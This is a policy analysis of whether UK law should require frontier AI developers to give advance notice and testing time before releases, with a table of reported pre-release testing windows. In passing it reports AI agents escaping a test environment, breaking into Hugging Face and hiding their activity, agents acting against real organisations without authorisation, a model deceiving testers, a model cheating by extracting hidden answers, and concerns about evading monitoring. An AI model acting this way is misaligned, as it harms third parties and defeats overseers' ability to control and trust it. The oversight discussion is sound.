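# Advance notice and testing time before the release of frontier AI models: what a UK law could require

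## Why a power to test models depends on early warning

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build these models. Before a company releases one, its staff test it for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping somebody make a biological weapon. They also test the safeguards that should keep users away from those abilities. Some governments have set up bodies to run similar tests independently. The British one is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models by agreement with their developers. No UK law obliges a developer to let AISI test its models or to tell the government that a release is coming.

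Much of the British debate concerns the right to test models, but how useful that right is depends on how much time is left to use it. A testing body that first learns of a model from the launch announcement has no time to test it before release. The stage of a model's life at which the developer must notify the body determines how much time it has, so it helps to follow one model from beginning to end.

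### From training run to public release

A developer commits to a frontier model months before the model exists. It reserves chips and data-centre space and sets a budget for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations the training will take. Lawmakers use this number as a rough measure of capability, partly because a developer can estimate it in advance and count it during training. The developer could give the earliest warning at this stage, before there is a model to test. Unless it does, outsiders see very little, perhaps a large order for chips.

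The first long stage of training produces a model that is good at predicting text but not much use to customers. The developer then trains it further to follow instructions, use software tools and refuse certain requests, saving versions along the way. Outside testers can already learn a fair amount about the model's capabilities from these versions, but much less about its safeguards, which the developer may still be building.

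The company's own staff are usually the first to use a new model. They use it to write code and run experiments, sometimes well before any customer sees it. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), wrote that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence this has made development faster. Things can also go wrong during internal use. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing by Rough (2026), describes an internal evaluation in July 2026 in which agents running on an OpenAI model got out of their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents then took steps to conceal their activity. A duty that begins only with a planned release would not cover such an incident.

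Eventually the company settles on a release candidate, the version it intends to release, with its safeguards in place, and sets a date. Some companies run a staged release, giving the model to selected partners before the public, so people outside the company know about it and may talk. After public release, the company usually keeps the model on its own computers and customers use it over the internet, so the company can still correct or withdraw it. In an open-weight release, the company publishes the model's parameters for anyone to download, and nobody can undo that.

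An outside tester could first hear of a model at almost any point between the training budget and the launch. Earlier warning is not always better, because a model still in training will change a good deal before anyone uses it, and the company may never release it. But a warning during training does leave plenty of time, while one that arrives with the release candidate concerns the right version but may leave only a few days to test it.

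### Notice, testing time and bans on release

Suppose a law lets a regulator demand access to any frontier model, requires the developer to grant it within 10 days, and contains nothing else. On the day a model launches, the regulator reads the company's announcement and demands access. The developer grants it on the tenth day, as the law allows. By then the public has been using the model for ten days, and the regulator has not begun testing it.

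This regulator lacks a notification duty, a legal obligation on the developer to tell a public authority about a model or a planned release. Such a duty needs a trigger, the event that makes notification due, such as training compute crossing a set threshold or the company deciding on a release date. The duty may also set a notice period, the minimum time between notification and release. The testing window, the time in which outside testers can use the model before release, is often shorter than the notice period because getting access takes up part of that period.

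The table below shows variations on the example. The regulator always sends its demand on the day it hears of the model, and the developer takes the full 10 days unless the row gives another figure. The numbers are illustrative.

| Rule | Regulator hears | Testers get in | Testing days before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notification duty | Launch day | 10 days after launch | 0 |
| 10 days' notice | 10 days before launch | Launch day | 0 |
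| 30 days' notice | 30 days before launch | 20 days before launch | 20 |
| 30 days' notice, access 15 days late | 30 days before launch | 5 days before launch | 5 |
| 30 days' notice, access 15 days late, clock stopped | 30 days before the planned launch | 20 days before the new launch date | 20 |

If the wait for access is as long as the notice period, no time is left for testing. Even the 20 days in the third row overstate the useful testing time, because the developer needs some time at the end to fix what the testers find. If the notice period is N days, the wait for access A days and the time for repairs R days, the useful testing time is N − A − R. With 30 days' notice, a 10-day wait and 7 days for repairs, that is 13 days. Lawmakers who want more testing time can lengthen the notice period, which may delay a release, or shorten the wait for access, which need not delay it.

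In the last row, the authority suspends the waiting period ("stops the clock") until it receives the access or information it has asked for. The developer is 15 days late in providing it, so the launch moves back by 15 days. Without this rule, a developer would gain by being slow, because the waiting period would keep running during the delay.

A standstill bans a developer from going ahead until a waiting period has ended or the authority has cleared the step. Unlike a notice period alone, it makes early release itself unlawful. If the only penalty for releasing on day 12 of a 30-day notice period is a fine for bad notice, a company in a close race may decide that the fine costs less than the delay. If the standstill expires automatically, the developer can launch the next morning even if testers find something alarming on the last afternoon. If it lasts until the authority gives clearance,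 the authority holds a veto and needs the staff and legal standards to use it.

### What AISI can do and what it cannot compel

AISI has none of these powers. The British government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. According to Rough, it was the first state-sponsored organisation in the world to focus on the safety of advanced AI in the public interest, and its main job is to test new models before and after release. The AI minister, Narayan, said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) that it had over a hundred technical staff. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) gives its funding as £80 million a year, citing a speech by Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6.

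AISI is strong for a government laboratory, but it is still a research organisation. It cannot demand a model, decide when it receives one, or delay a release because of what it finds.

AISI relies on an agreement made at the UK's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where developers agreed to submit new models for testing. Computer Weekly reported in 2024 that the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was concerned by accounts in Politico that AISI had failed to get access to some models before deployment. In a statement carried by WiredGov that May, the committee said the next government should publicly name any developer that did not submit its models. Naming a company after a release is easy and may well affect its next release, but it comes too late for the model already on sale to be tested before deployment.

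Google gave AISI its Gemini 2.5 Pro model only after releasing it on 25 March 2025, a company spokesperson told TIME. An American developer's willingness to share a model is not always enough either, given the White House's request to withhold models from AISI. These cases do not show that developers generally refuse access. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models in October 2026, after work with leading developers and the US government. But AISI has no assurance that it will receive the next model in time, or that it will hear of it before the public does.

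### The bill that has not arrived

Before taking office, Labour promised to change this. Its 2024 manifesto included a commitment to "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and that year's King's Speech, which sets out the government's legislative plans, contained a similar one. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* describes the government as drafting a bill at the time on the public-safety risks of frontier AI. As Rough records, ministers have introduced no such legislation. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave them powers to make regulations on AI safety, particularly on harms from illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used those powers by mid-October 2026.

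The Hugging Face break-in reopened the question of legislation. On 4 September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether he was considering statutory requirements. She also asked how confident the government was in developers' own tests before deployment (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). That month the Guardian reported that work on compulsory testing before launch had lapsed. Publicly, however, Narayan left the option open, and on 23 September he wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026).

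Days later, at the Labour Party conference, he sounded less inclined to legislate. He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that would surpass human control, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build one and because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in the country. He would therefore not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, quotes a technology lawyer, John Buyers, who thought the minister was overstating the law because a developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a civil lawsuit, which is not the same as a ban. The minister's argument hardly matters for advance notice, because it concerns training in Britain and most of the models that reach British users come from companies abroad.

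Pressure also came from Parliament, where the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a group of MPs and peers, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) on 14 September. The report deals mainly with discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get a remedy, but it has a section on evaluation and testing by regulators before a product reaches the market. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* that the committee wants a new body to oversee the entire AI supply chain. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counts 20 recommendations, including due diligence duties on developers and on the organisations that deploy their systems. The government missed its two-month deadline to reply and had still not responded by 17 November.

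On 12 October 2026, the government announced measures on resilience. Ministers would consider using the regime around the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as hospitals and utilities, to get serious AI incidents and near misses identified and reported. AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre would work out how to respond when AI agents cause an incident. The government would also support AI verification, which means checking companies' claims about how they built and tested their systems. In his speech that day, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". He also told companies, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system", which leaves the decision with the developer. Incident reports come after something has happened or nearly happened, so even a strict reporting rule would not give AISI notice of a launch planned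 for next month.

### Ten gaps

A day after those announcements, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee began a long inquiry. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explained why they had left over safety concerns. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then answered questions, including on how they work with AISI, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

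Its first report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), came out on 18 November. The MPs praise AISI highly and then point out that it "is not a regulator", and that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access before release nor any action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. They identify ten gaps in the British framework:

1. no definition of which harms and how much risk the country accepts
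2. no statutory power to obtain access to models
3. no independent check on developers' safety claims
4. too little control over training, containment and use inside the company
5. no requirement to produce evidence of safety before release
6. no compulsory reporting of incidents
7. no power to restrict or stop deployment
8. weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse
9. inadequate rules on liability and redress
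10. too little protection for whistleblowers

Several of these depend on timing. A regulator with a power of access but no advance notice may be in the position of the one in the example above, which gets access only on the tenth day. Evidence of safety before release is useful only if whoever reads it knows the release is near and has time to check the evidence. A power to stop deployment can still do some good after launch if the developer runs the model on its own machines, but it is useless for an open-weight model once the weights have been released. Control over use inside the company needs a much earlier trigger than a release date, since staff may have been working with the model for months by the time the company sets one.

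The committee suggests that five approaches may be needed together: targeted legislation for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention.

### Whether to compel

The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, moved some way towards the committee's position on 30 November, when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, made up of Commons committee chairs. He read out AISI's warning that, on the present course, "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", a judgement that AISI's directors called highly uncertain. He then set out four principles: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent verification, and AI for good. For verification, he suggested that independent experts might work inside the companies, according to the transcript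 in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

These are principles for an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which Burnham wants to reach during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. At home, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he is asking companies to be transparent and offering them AISI's help with evaluation, which they may decline.

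Metreweli went further in Doha on 5 December. She called on developers to give independent researchers access to advanced models, including open-weight models, before commercial release. She contrasted AISI's £80 million a year with worldwide spending on AI of more than £2 trillion. She also wanted independent evaluation to become an established requirement, like safety assessment in aviation and pharmaceuticals. Manufacturers in those industries cannot sell a product without approval, so they go to the regulator long before the sale, and the regulator needs no other way to find out about the product. AISI has no power to approve models, so developers have no legal reason to come to it.

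The next day the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected compulsory independent testing in an interview with the BBC. He accepted that the public wants clear action, but said it was "not as easy" as "pass a law and these risks will go away" (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). The most advanced models come first from the United States and then, after a lag, from China, so he said this was "not something any one country could pass a law for". His main fear was that a legal step could lose Britain access to frontier models, which he called counterproductive (Faisal, 2026, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*). He said Britain relies on sector-based oversight (EconoTimes, 2026, *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight*), under which each existing regulator deals with AI in its own field. The Tony Blair Institute sees merit in this but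 notes that many of those regulators lack resources, powers and technical expertise, and a general-purpose model belongs to no single field before its release.

Reynolds has a serious point about jurisdiction, which the business committee largely concedes. Most of the leading developers have their headquarters beyond the reach of British law, and Chinese companies in particular are publishing more and more open-weight models. If Britain banned a model that was on sale everywhere else, a criminal abroad could still use it against a British hospital, and the ban might well stop the hospital from using it in defence. That would be a real loss, because frontier AI helped to find and fix over a thousand potential vulnerabilities in government systems during two government pilots.

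Still, Parliament can attach conditions to sales in Britain, wherever the seller has its headquarters. British organisations mostly get advanced AI through software subscriptions and cloud services, as Business Quarter points out, and conditions on those sales could affect which systems are available. A British law could regulate foreign developers this way, but they could retaliate by launching late in Britain or not at all. How likely they are to do that depends on what the law requires. A month-long standstill that applied only in Britain would give a company a clear reason to launch there last. A duty to tell AISI in confidence that a release is a month away would create some paperwork and a risk of leaks, but it wouldn't delay the launch if the company already plans that far ahead. Reynolds's objection is strong against a long standstill but much weaker against notice. Notice would be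 of some use even if Britain never blocked a release, because AISI could ask for access while there was still time to test, and the people who defend British networks could prepare.

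## How much time outside testers have been given

Developers have given outside testers anything from no time to about six months with a model before release. The longest reported period was for OpenAI's GPT-4, before any government had a body to test frontier models. For the models of 2026, British ministers and officials have mostly said that AISI tested a model before release, but not for how long. The rest of the evidence comes from companies' safety reports, testers' own reports and leaks to newspapers.

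### The promises made at Bletchley and Seoul

The Bletchley agreement of November 2023 provided for testing before and after release, but it set no minimum testing time and did not specify which version of a model the testers should get. A company could comply by handing over a model the day before launch.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, where appropriate, to consider the results of outside evaluations, including those by their home governments. The commitments also didn't specify a number of days. The home government of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta is the US government, so a company that shows a model to US government testers but not to AISI could argue that it is keeping its Seoul promise, though it would find it harder to argue that it had kept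 to what it agreed at Bletchley.

That same month the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee tried to find out what the Bletchley agreement had produced. It asked the government to confirm which models AISI had tested before deployment, what the tests had found and whether the developers had changed anything as a result, Computer Weekly reported. It also wanted ministers to publish any developer's reasons for refusing access, according to WiredGov.

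Ministers have since become reluctant to share this kind of information. In January 2026 the government was asked in a parliamentary question whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI their latest models before deployment, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

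### From six months to a few days at OpenAI

The longest testing period on record is for GPT-4. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that testers had six months with the model before OpenAI released it in March 2023. One tester told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4 describes outside experts working first with early versions and later with versions that had some of the safeguards. But the team that tested whether the model could act on its own, which later became the non-profit METR, never had the version that OpenAI released to the public.

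OpenAI was moving much faster by May 2024, when it launched GPT-4o. The Washington Post reported that July that the company's safety staff had squeezed their tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet the launch date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but accepted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The one-week figure covers OpenAI's own staff rather than outside testers, but a company that gives its own safety team a week for these tests is unlikely to give outsiders much longer with the same version.

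In February 2025, METR wrote that OpenAI had given it an earlier version of GPT-4.5 a week before release. This is a firmer figure because the tester itself gave it on the record, about one named model.

Two months later, the Financial Times reported a wider change. Its unnamed sources said that OpenAI was now giving staff and outside groups days for tests that had once been given months, and that some testers had less than a week with its next model, o3. METR, which also tested o3, wrote that it had done so in a relatively short time and with only simple software for letting the model use tools, and that more work might have drawn better performance out of the model. METR's account supports the general complaint about short testing time but does not confirm the newspaper's figure.

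AISI's early reports are vaguer about testing time. In late 2024, AISI and its American counterpart, now called CAISI, tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Both reports describe the testing time as limited but don't give its length.

Testers with early access may also be examining a version that the developer doesn't intend to release. In 2025 Apollo Research, a British testing company, examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and found so much deception that it advised against releasing that version. Anthropic published the advice and said it had largely fixed the problem in later versions. The warning was useful to Anthropic, which still had time to act on it, but the public learned little from it about how the released model behaved.

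### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the meaning of "deployment"

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling it "experimental". It gave AISI the model only after the launch, and published its first safety document for the model about three weeks after the launch. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google said that it was honouring its commitments and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, went through safety checks by AISI and other outside testers.

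Google's statements are compatible if deployment begins when a model stops being experimental. The parliamentarians wanted Google to count a model as deployed once the public could use it. Their definition is better for safety, because someone planning a cyberattack can use an experimental model as easily as a finished one. The wording of the Seoul text allowed Google to dispute this definition, and AISI had no power to settle the dispute.

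### AISI's access in 2026

AISI did get early access to some of the most important models of 2026, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Finance ministers and central bankers feared that attackers could use Mythos to attack the financial system. A government minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that AISI was one of "only a handful of organisations" with access to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, before their release, and that this access had helped to identify risks in advance. The minister's statement, in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), does not show how many days AISI had or whether it had the final safeguards to test.

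OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on Thursday 3 September. The following week, a Cabinet Office spokesperson said that "only last week" AISI had tested the model before its public release, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Taken literally, this would put the testing between Monday 31 August, a bank holiday, and that Thursday. But the spokesperson may well have meant only that AISI finished its tests that week, so the remark is weak evidence for a three-day window. It would be useful to know how long AISI had with the model, because OpenAI itself rates Astra's cybersecurity capability as "critical".

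Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in the same week without submitting it to AISI. Citing the Financial Times, Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that only American vetting organisations had received the model for testing and that Anthropic had never bypassed AISI before. The Cabinet Office did not address the omission directly, but said that AISI continued to work closely with Anthropic and other companies. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that the news raised fears in Britain that Washington alone would review frontier models.

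Anthropic staged the release, first offering Mythos 5.1 to approved American organisations working on cyber defence and the life sciences. It said it was working with the US government to extend access to partners in the US and abroad. AISI could therefore still have tested the model before most foreign users got it, but it had not done so before the first release, when organisations outside Anthropic began using the model.

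On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to withhold the new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. Neither company answered Kelly's request for confirmation.

AISI regained access after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. By then the three models had been out for nearly three weeks. Narayan said he was "very confident" AISI would be able to test the latest models. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said more cautiously that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

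### The windows on record

The table lists these cases in order of release. "Length not given" means that testing took place before release but the source does not give its length.

| Model and release | Tester | Time before release | Version supplied | Who gave the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Outside experts | About six months | Early versions, then some with partial safeguards | Unnamed sources in the Financial Times for the time; OpenAI for the versions |
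| GPT-4o, May 2024 | OpenAI's own staff | One week | Not stated | Unnamed sources in the Washington Post |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet upgrade and o1, late 2024 | AISI and its American counterpart | "Limited" | Pre-release versions | The testers |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | One week | Earlier version | METR |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | AISI | None | None before release | Google, to TIME |
| o3, April 2025 | Some of the testers | Less than a week | Not stated | Unnamed sources in the Financial Times |
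| Gemini 3, November 2025 | AISI | Length not given | Not stated | Parliamentary question in Parallel Parliament |
| Claude Mythos and Fable, 2026 | AISI | Length not given | Not stated | Minister in the Lords |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | AISI | Length not given | Not stated | Cabinet Office |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | AISI | None before the first release | None before the first release | Jones, relaying the Financial Times |
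| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, September 2026 | AISI | Reportedly none | Reportedly none | Kelly, relaying Politico |

Apart from the cases of no access, only four rows give a length of time. All four concern OpenAI, and one of them is about the company's own staff. They show a fairly clear fall, from about six months in 2023 to a week or less by early 2025. These figures are too few to give an industry average, and they do not show how long AISI usually gets.

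A week is a short time for outside testing. If repairs take seven days, as the earlier example assumed, a one-week window leaves no time for testing. In practice testers and developers work in parallel, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI's pre-deployment tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, so the existing windows are evidently useful. But a tester who finds a serious problem on the sixth day has to rely on the company to postpone its launch.

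The gaps in the table probably distort it in both directions. Ministers have good reason to mention a successful test like that of Mythos and little reason to volunteer that AISI never received a model, so official statements make access look more regular than it is. Leaks have the opposite bias, because an employee who thinks a test was rushed is more likely to ring a journalist than one who had plenty of time. The table also has no row for Meta, xAI or any Chinese company, which may mean that no outside tester had early access to their models or simply that nobody disclosed it.

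### What the October hearing added

The Commons business committee had a chance to fill some of these gaps on 13 October 2026, the day after the government announced that AISI would keep its access. The committee had already published a list of possible questions, including whether companies should decide for themselves if a model is powerful enough to need independent testing or the law should require testing before release (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026)).

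The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) shows that the committee heard from the four developers' policy staff, then from Henry de Zoete of AISI and Cat Little, the Cabinet Office's most senior official. These witnesses were well placed to say how much time outside testers have been given. In the committee's account of the session, its chair, Liam Byrne, complained of "disarray among the tech giants" over safety rules and said senior officials had admitted that the government had not yet decided how or when to act. His summary gives no testing times.

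### Why developers keep the windows short

OpenAI told the Financial Times in 2025 that it had automated many of its tests, so it could do in days what used to take much longer, and that it believed it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. It also defended testing earlier versions of its models, saying that these were practically identical to the ones it released.

This argument has some merit, since a company that runs the same thousand test questions on every model should get faster at it. But automation helps most with tests that somebody has already designed, and the GPT-4 tester's example was of capabilities that people found only after two months of looking. An outside tester also can't check the claim about near-identical versions without access to the final model, which is usually the last thing to be ready.

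The newspaper's sources blamed competition. OpenAI was under pressure to release new models quickly and keep its lead, and a rival might launch first during any extra week of testing. This explanation fits the GPT-4o episode, in which OpenAI set the launch date first and safety staff had to fit their work in before it. If the explanation is right, companies will not lengthen testing periods much on their own, even if their safety staff want them to, because a company that waits alone risks falling behind its rivals. A notice period that applied to every developer would reduce that risk.

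When Anthropic left AISI out in September 2026, it was offering Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations and coordinating any wider access with the US government. Over the summer the Trump administration had banned exports of the earlier generation of the model, then lifted the ban, so Anthropic had reason to be careful about sending the next one abroad. The reported White House request later that month gave both Anthropic and OpenAI a further reason to keep AISI waiting. More efficient testing or a longer timetable at the company would not have helped in these cases. Under a British notification duty, AISI would at least have known that the models were coming, but the duty alone could not have secured the US government's agreement to let AISI test them.

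## How long useful testing takes

A week is long enough to put thousands of prepared questions to a model, but far too short for an experiment with human volunteers. Parliament has to decide which tests to allow time for before it can decide how much notice to require.

AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an October 2024 post, gives the most useful public estimate and sorts tests into three tiers. Light testing is automated and takes a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. Standard testing takes one to two weeks because staff try to get the best performance out of the model and devise new attacks on it. Elevated testing can take several weeks because it relies heavily on specialists and sometimes on volunteers. These figures are more useful for planning than for showing how long tests take today, because AISI described the tiers as an ideal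 it was still working towards, and models and testing tools have changed a great deal since.

### From first access to retest

Evaluators can get access to a model quickly. METR received an early version of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November 2025 and could read the model's written reasoning a day later. On 5 November it also sent OpenAI a list of questions, such as whether training could have taught the model to hide information, and it had answers to the most important ones on 10 November. Meanwhile, METR had received a newer version. It learned on 11 November that this version was final, and on 12 November that a bug might have distorted the results and that it should ideally rerun the tests. It sent OpenAI a draft report on 14 November. The whole evaluation took two weeks, and most of the reported results date from after the bug warning.

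Testers also need somewhere safe to run a dangerous model. In 2026 AISI disclosed that during one of its routine cyber tests, AI agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without authorisation. It has since tightened the security of its test environment. AISI has spent two years on its testing platform, so it doesn't have to build a new environment for each model. A new testing body would need far longer to set up.

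Automated question sets are the fastest tests. The model answers questions in a field such as chemistry, and a second model marks the answers against a scheme specialists wrote. AISI designs these tests and drafts the reports before it receives the model, so testing can begin at once.

A capable model may score low because the testers failed to get its best work out of it. To check for this, they rewrite the instructions, give the model better software tools, train it further on similar tasks or get round its refusals. Evaluators call this elicitation, and AISI's standard tier allows one to two weeks for it. But Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that testers with one to three weeks can often find only the obvious weaknesses, since they usually lack the time to design new tests, adapt old ones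 or rerun those that failed. Deeper access can partly make up for a short testing period. For instance, testers need fewer samples to get a reliable result if they can see the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word.

In a simulated cyberattack, the model gets tools and a network of test computers to break into. One of AISI's simulations, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI has not published a separate figure for how long this kind of test takes in calendar time, but it seems fair to assume the one to two weeks of its standard tier.

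Biology tests vary the most in length. The biosecurity group SecureBio spent eight days in April 2026 testing two early versions of GPT-5.5, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. An AI model compiled that list from public documents, and a person spot-checked it. A study with volunteers is a much bigger undertaking. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a design in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with the model and some without, and researchers measure how much the model improves their success rate. AISI puts such studies in its elevated tier, at several weeks. That probably excludes the time needed to recruit volunteers and obtain ethical approval.

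Testers attack a model's safeguards by looking for jailbreaks, inputs that get the model to do what its developer has trained it to refuse. According to miclchen's list, CAISI had one week with Claude Opus 4.5, including at least two or three days to look for jailbreaks. AISI suggests one to two weeks for its standard tier of testing, which covers new attack methods as well as known ones.

Testers then need time to interpret the results. METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated often, in one case by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it excluded those attempts, and over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success.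 METR considered none of these estimates robust and relied on other evidence to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. In AISI's light tier, checks and reporting extend a few days of testing to one or two weeks, which gives a rough idea of how long analysis takes.

There is no published figure for how long a developer's fixes take. A company may be able to adjust a filter in a day or two, while retraining a model to refuse a new class of request could take weeks. Testers should then retest the model, but they don't always get the chance. After AISI tested GPT-5.5, OpenAI changed the safeguards and said that its own testers had confirmed the launch version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak they had verified. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI was unable to check this properly. Retesting can be fairly quick if it only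 repeats known attacks, as OpenAI does when it runs jailbreaks from earlier rounds against GPT-6 Astra. It takes longer if testers also look for ways round the fix.

Many of these steps can overlap. Separate teams can run question sets, cyberattacks, biology tests and attacks on safeguards in the same fortnight, while analysts start on the early results. But fixes have to wait until testers have found a problem, and retests have to wait for the fixes. Even the tests run in parallel may take longer than expected, because testers often share a single connection to the model with a usage cap, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). One team's cyber tests may then delay another's biology tests.

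### A quick check and a full assessment

Because the parallel tests finish when the slowest one does, the time needed is:

total time = set-up + longest parallel test + analysis + fixes + retest

The table applies this to a quick check with automated questions and to a full assessment that includes a study with volunteers. All figures are in calendar days.

| Step | Quick check | Full assessment | Basis |
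|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up | 1 | 6 | METR's dates: one day to full access, six to the developer's key answers |
| Longest parallel test | 3 | 28 | AISI's "a few days" and "several weeks"; the exact numbers are assumptions |
| Analysis | 7 | 7 | Inference from AISI's light tier; an assumption for the full assessment |
| Fixes | 7 | 14 | Assumption |
| Retest | 2 | 7 | Assumption |
| Total | 20 | 62 | |

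If the testers find nothing to fix, the quick check ends after 11 days and the full assessment after 41. Neither total includes the wait before the developer gives the testers access. With the ten-day wait from the earlier example, the quick check would exactly fill a 30-day notice period, and the full assessment would need 72 days.

The full assessment could easily take longer. AISI moves a model to the next tier of testing when the previous tier produces a worrying result. If it ran the tiers strictly in order, the 3 days of light testing and perhaps 10 days of standard testing would come before the 28-day study, and the total would rise to 75 days. AISI could avoid this by starting the study immediately when the developer's own results suggest a large jump in ability.

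A developer can shorten this time by starting repairs as soon as it hears of the first jailbreak, without waiting for the report. AISI has also considered doing most of its testing on a "proxy", an earlier version that closely resembles the one the developer will release. If the volunteers worked with a proxy before the release candidate existed, the longest remaining test might take 10 days, and the total after access would fall from 62 days to 44. But it is hard to know how close the two versions are, which AISI called an open scientific question. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model may change significantly even in the last 20 business days before release.

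Other proposals fall between the quick check and the full assessment. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) suggests that American developers voluntarily let CAISI test models two or three weeks before general release, partly so that the government can help defenders prepare for models with dangerous cyber abilities. That period is enough for the quick check if the repairs are simple. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, says that testers often need at least 20 business days (four weeks) for a substantially new system, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives the same figure for most evaluations. The volunteer study in the table takes four weeks by itself.

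### What testers had to leave out

Some testers told Axios in July 2026 that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. They did not give their names or identify the models, so testers' published reports are better evidence.

Apollo Research received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, twelve days before the launch, but has indicated that it had less time than that for testing. It concluded that developing the experiments it needed would take a significant amount of time, and gave no formal assessment. According to miclchen's list, AISI had three working days with the same model. Anthropic acknowledged in its safety report on an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, that the outside testers had worked at fairly short notice.

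METR's two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also left gaps. METR could not complete a fair comparison to see whether the model would do better with OpenAI's own software for running it as an agent. It found no signs of deliberate underperformance in 81 records of the model's reasoning, but called the sample very limited and hoped to cover all its main tests in future. METR still concluded that the model posed low risk of the two kinds it had examined, mainly because the results were in line with the trend from earlier models. A short test may be adequate for a small improvement on a familiar model, but would leave much more doubt about a new kind of model.

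Some of the limits testers complain of have little to do with time. METR (2025) wrote that its tests of GPT-4.5 were not sufficient to rule out all large-scale risks, partly because tests before public release do not address the company's internal use of the model. METR said of GPT-5.6 Sol that a traditional test before release could not establish whether later models had merely learned to evade monitoring, because testers would need deep access to the company's internal systems to find out.

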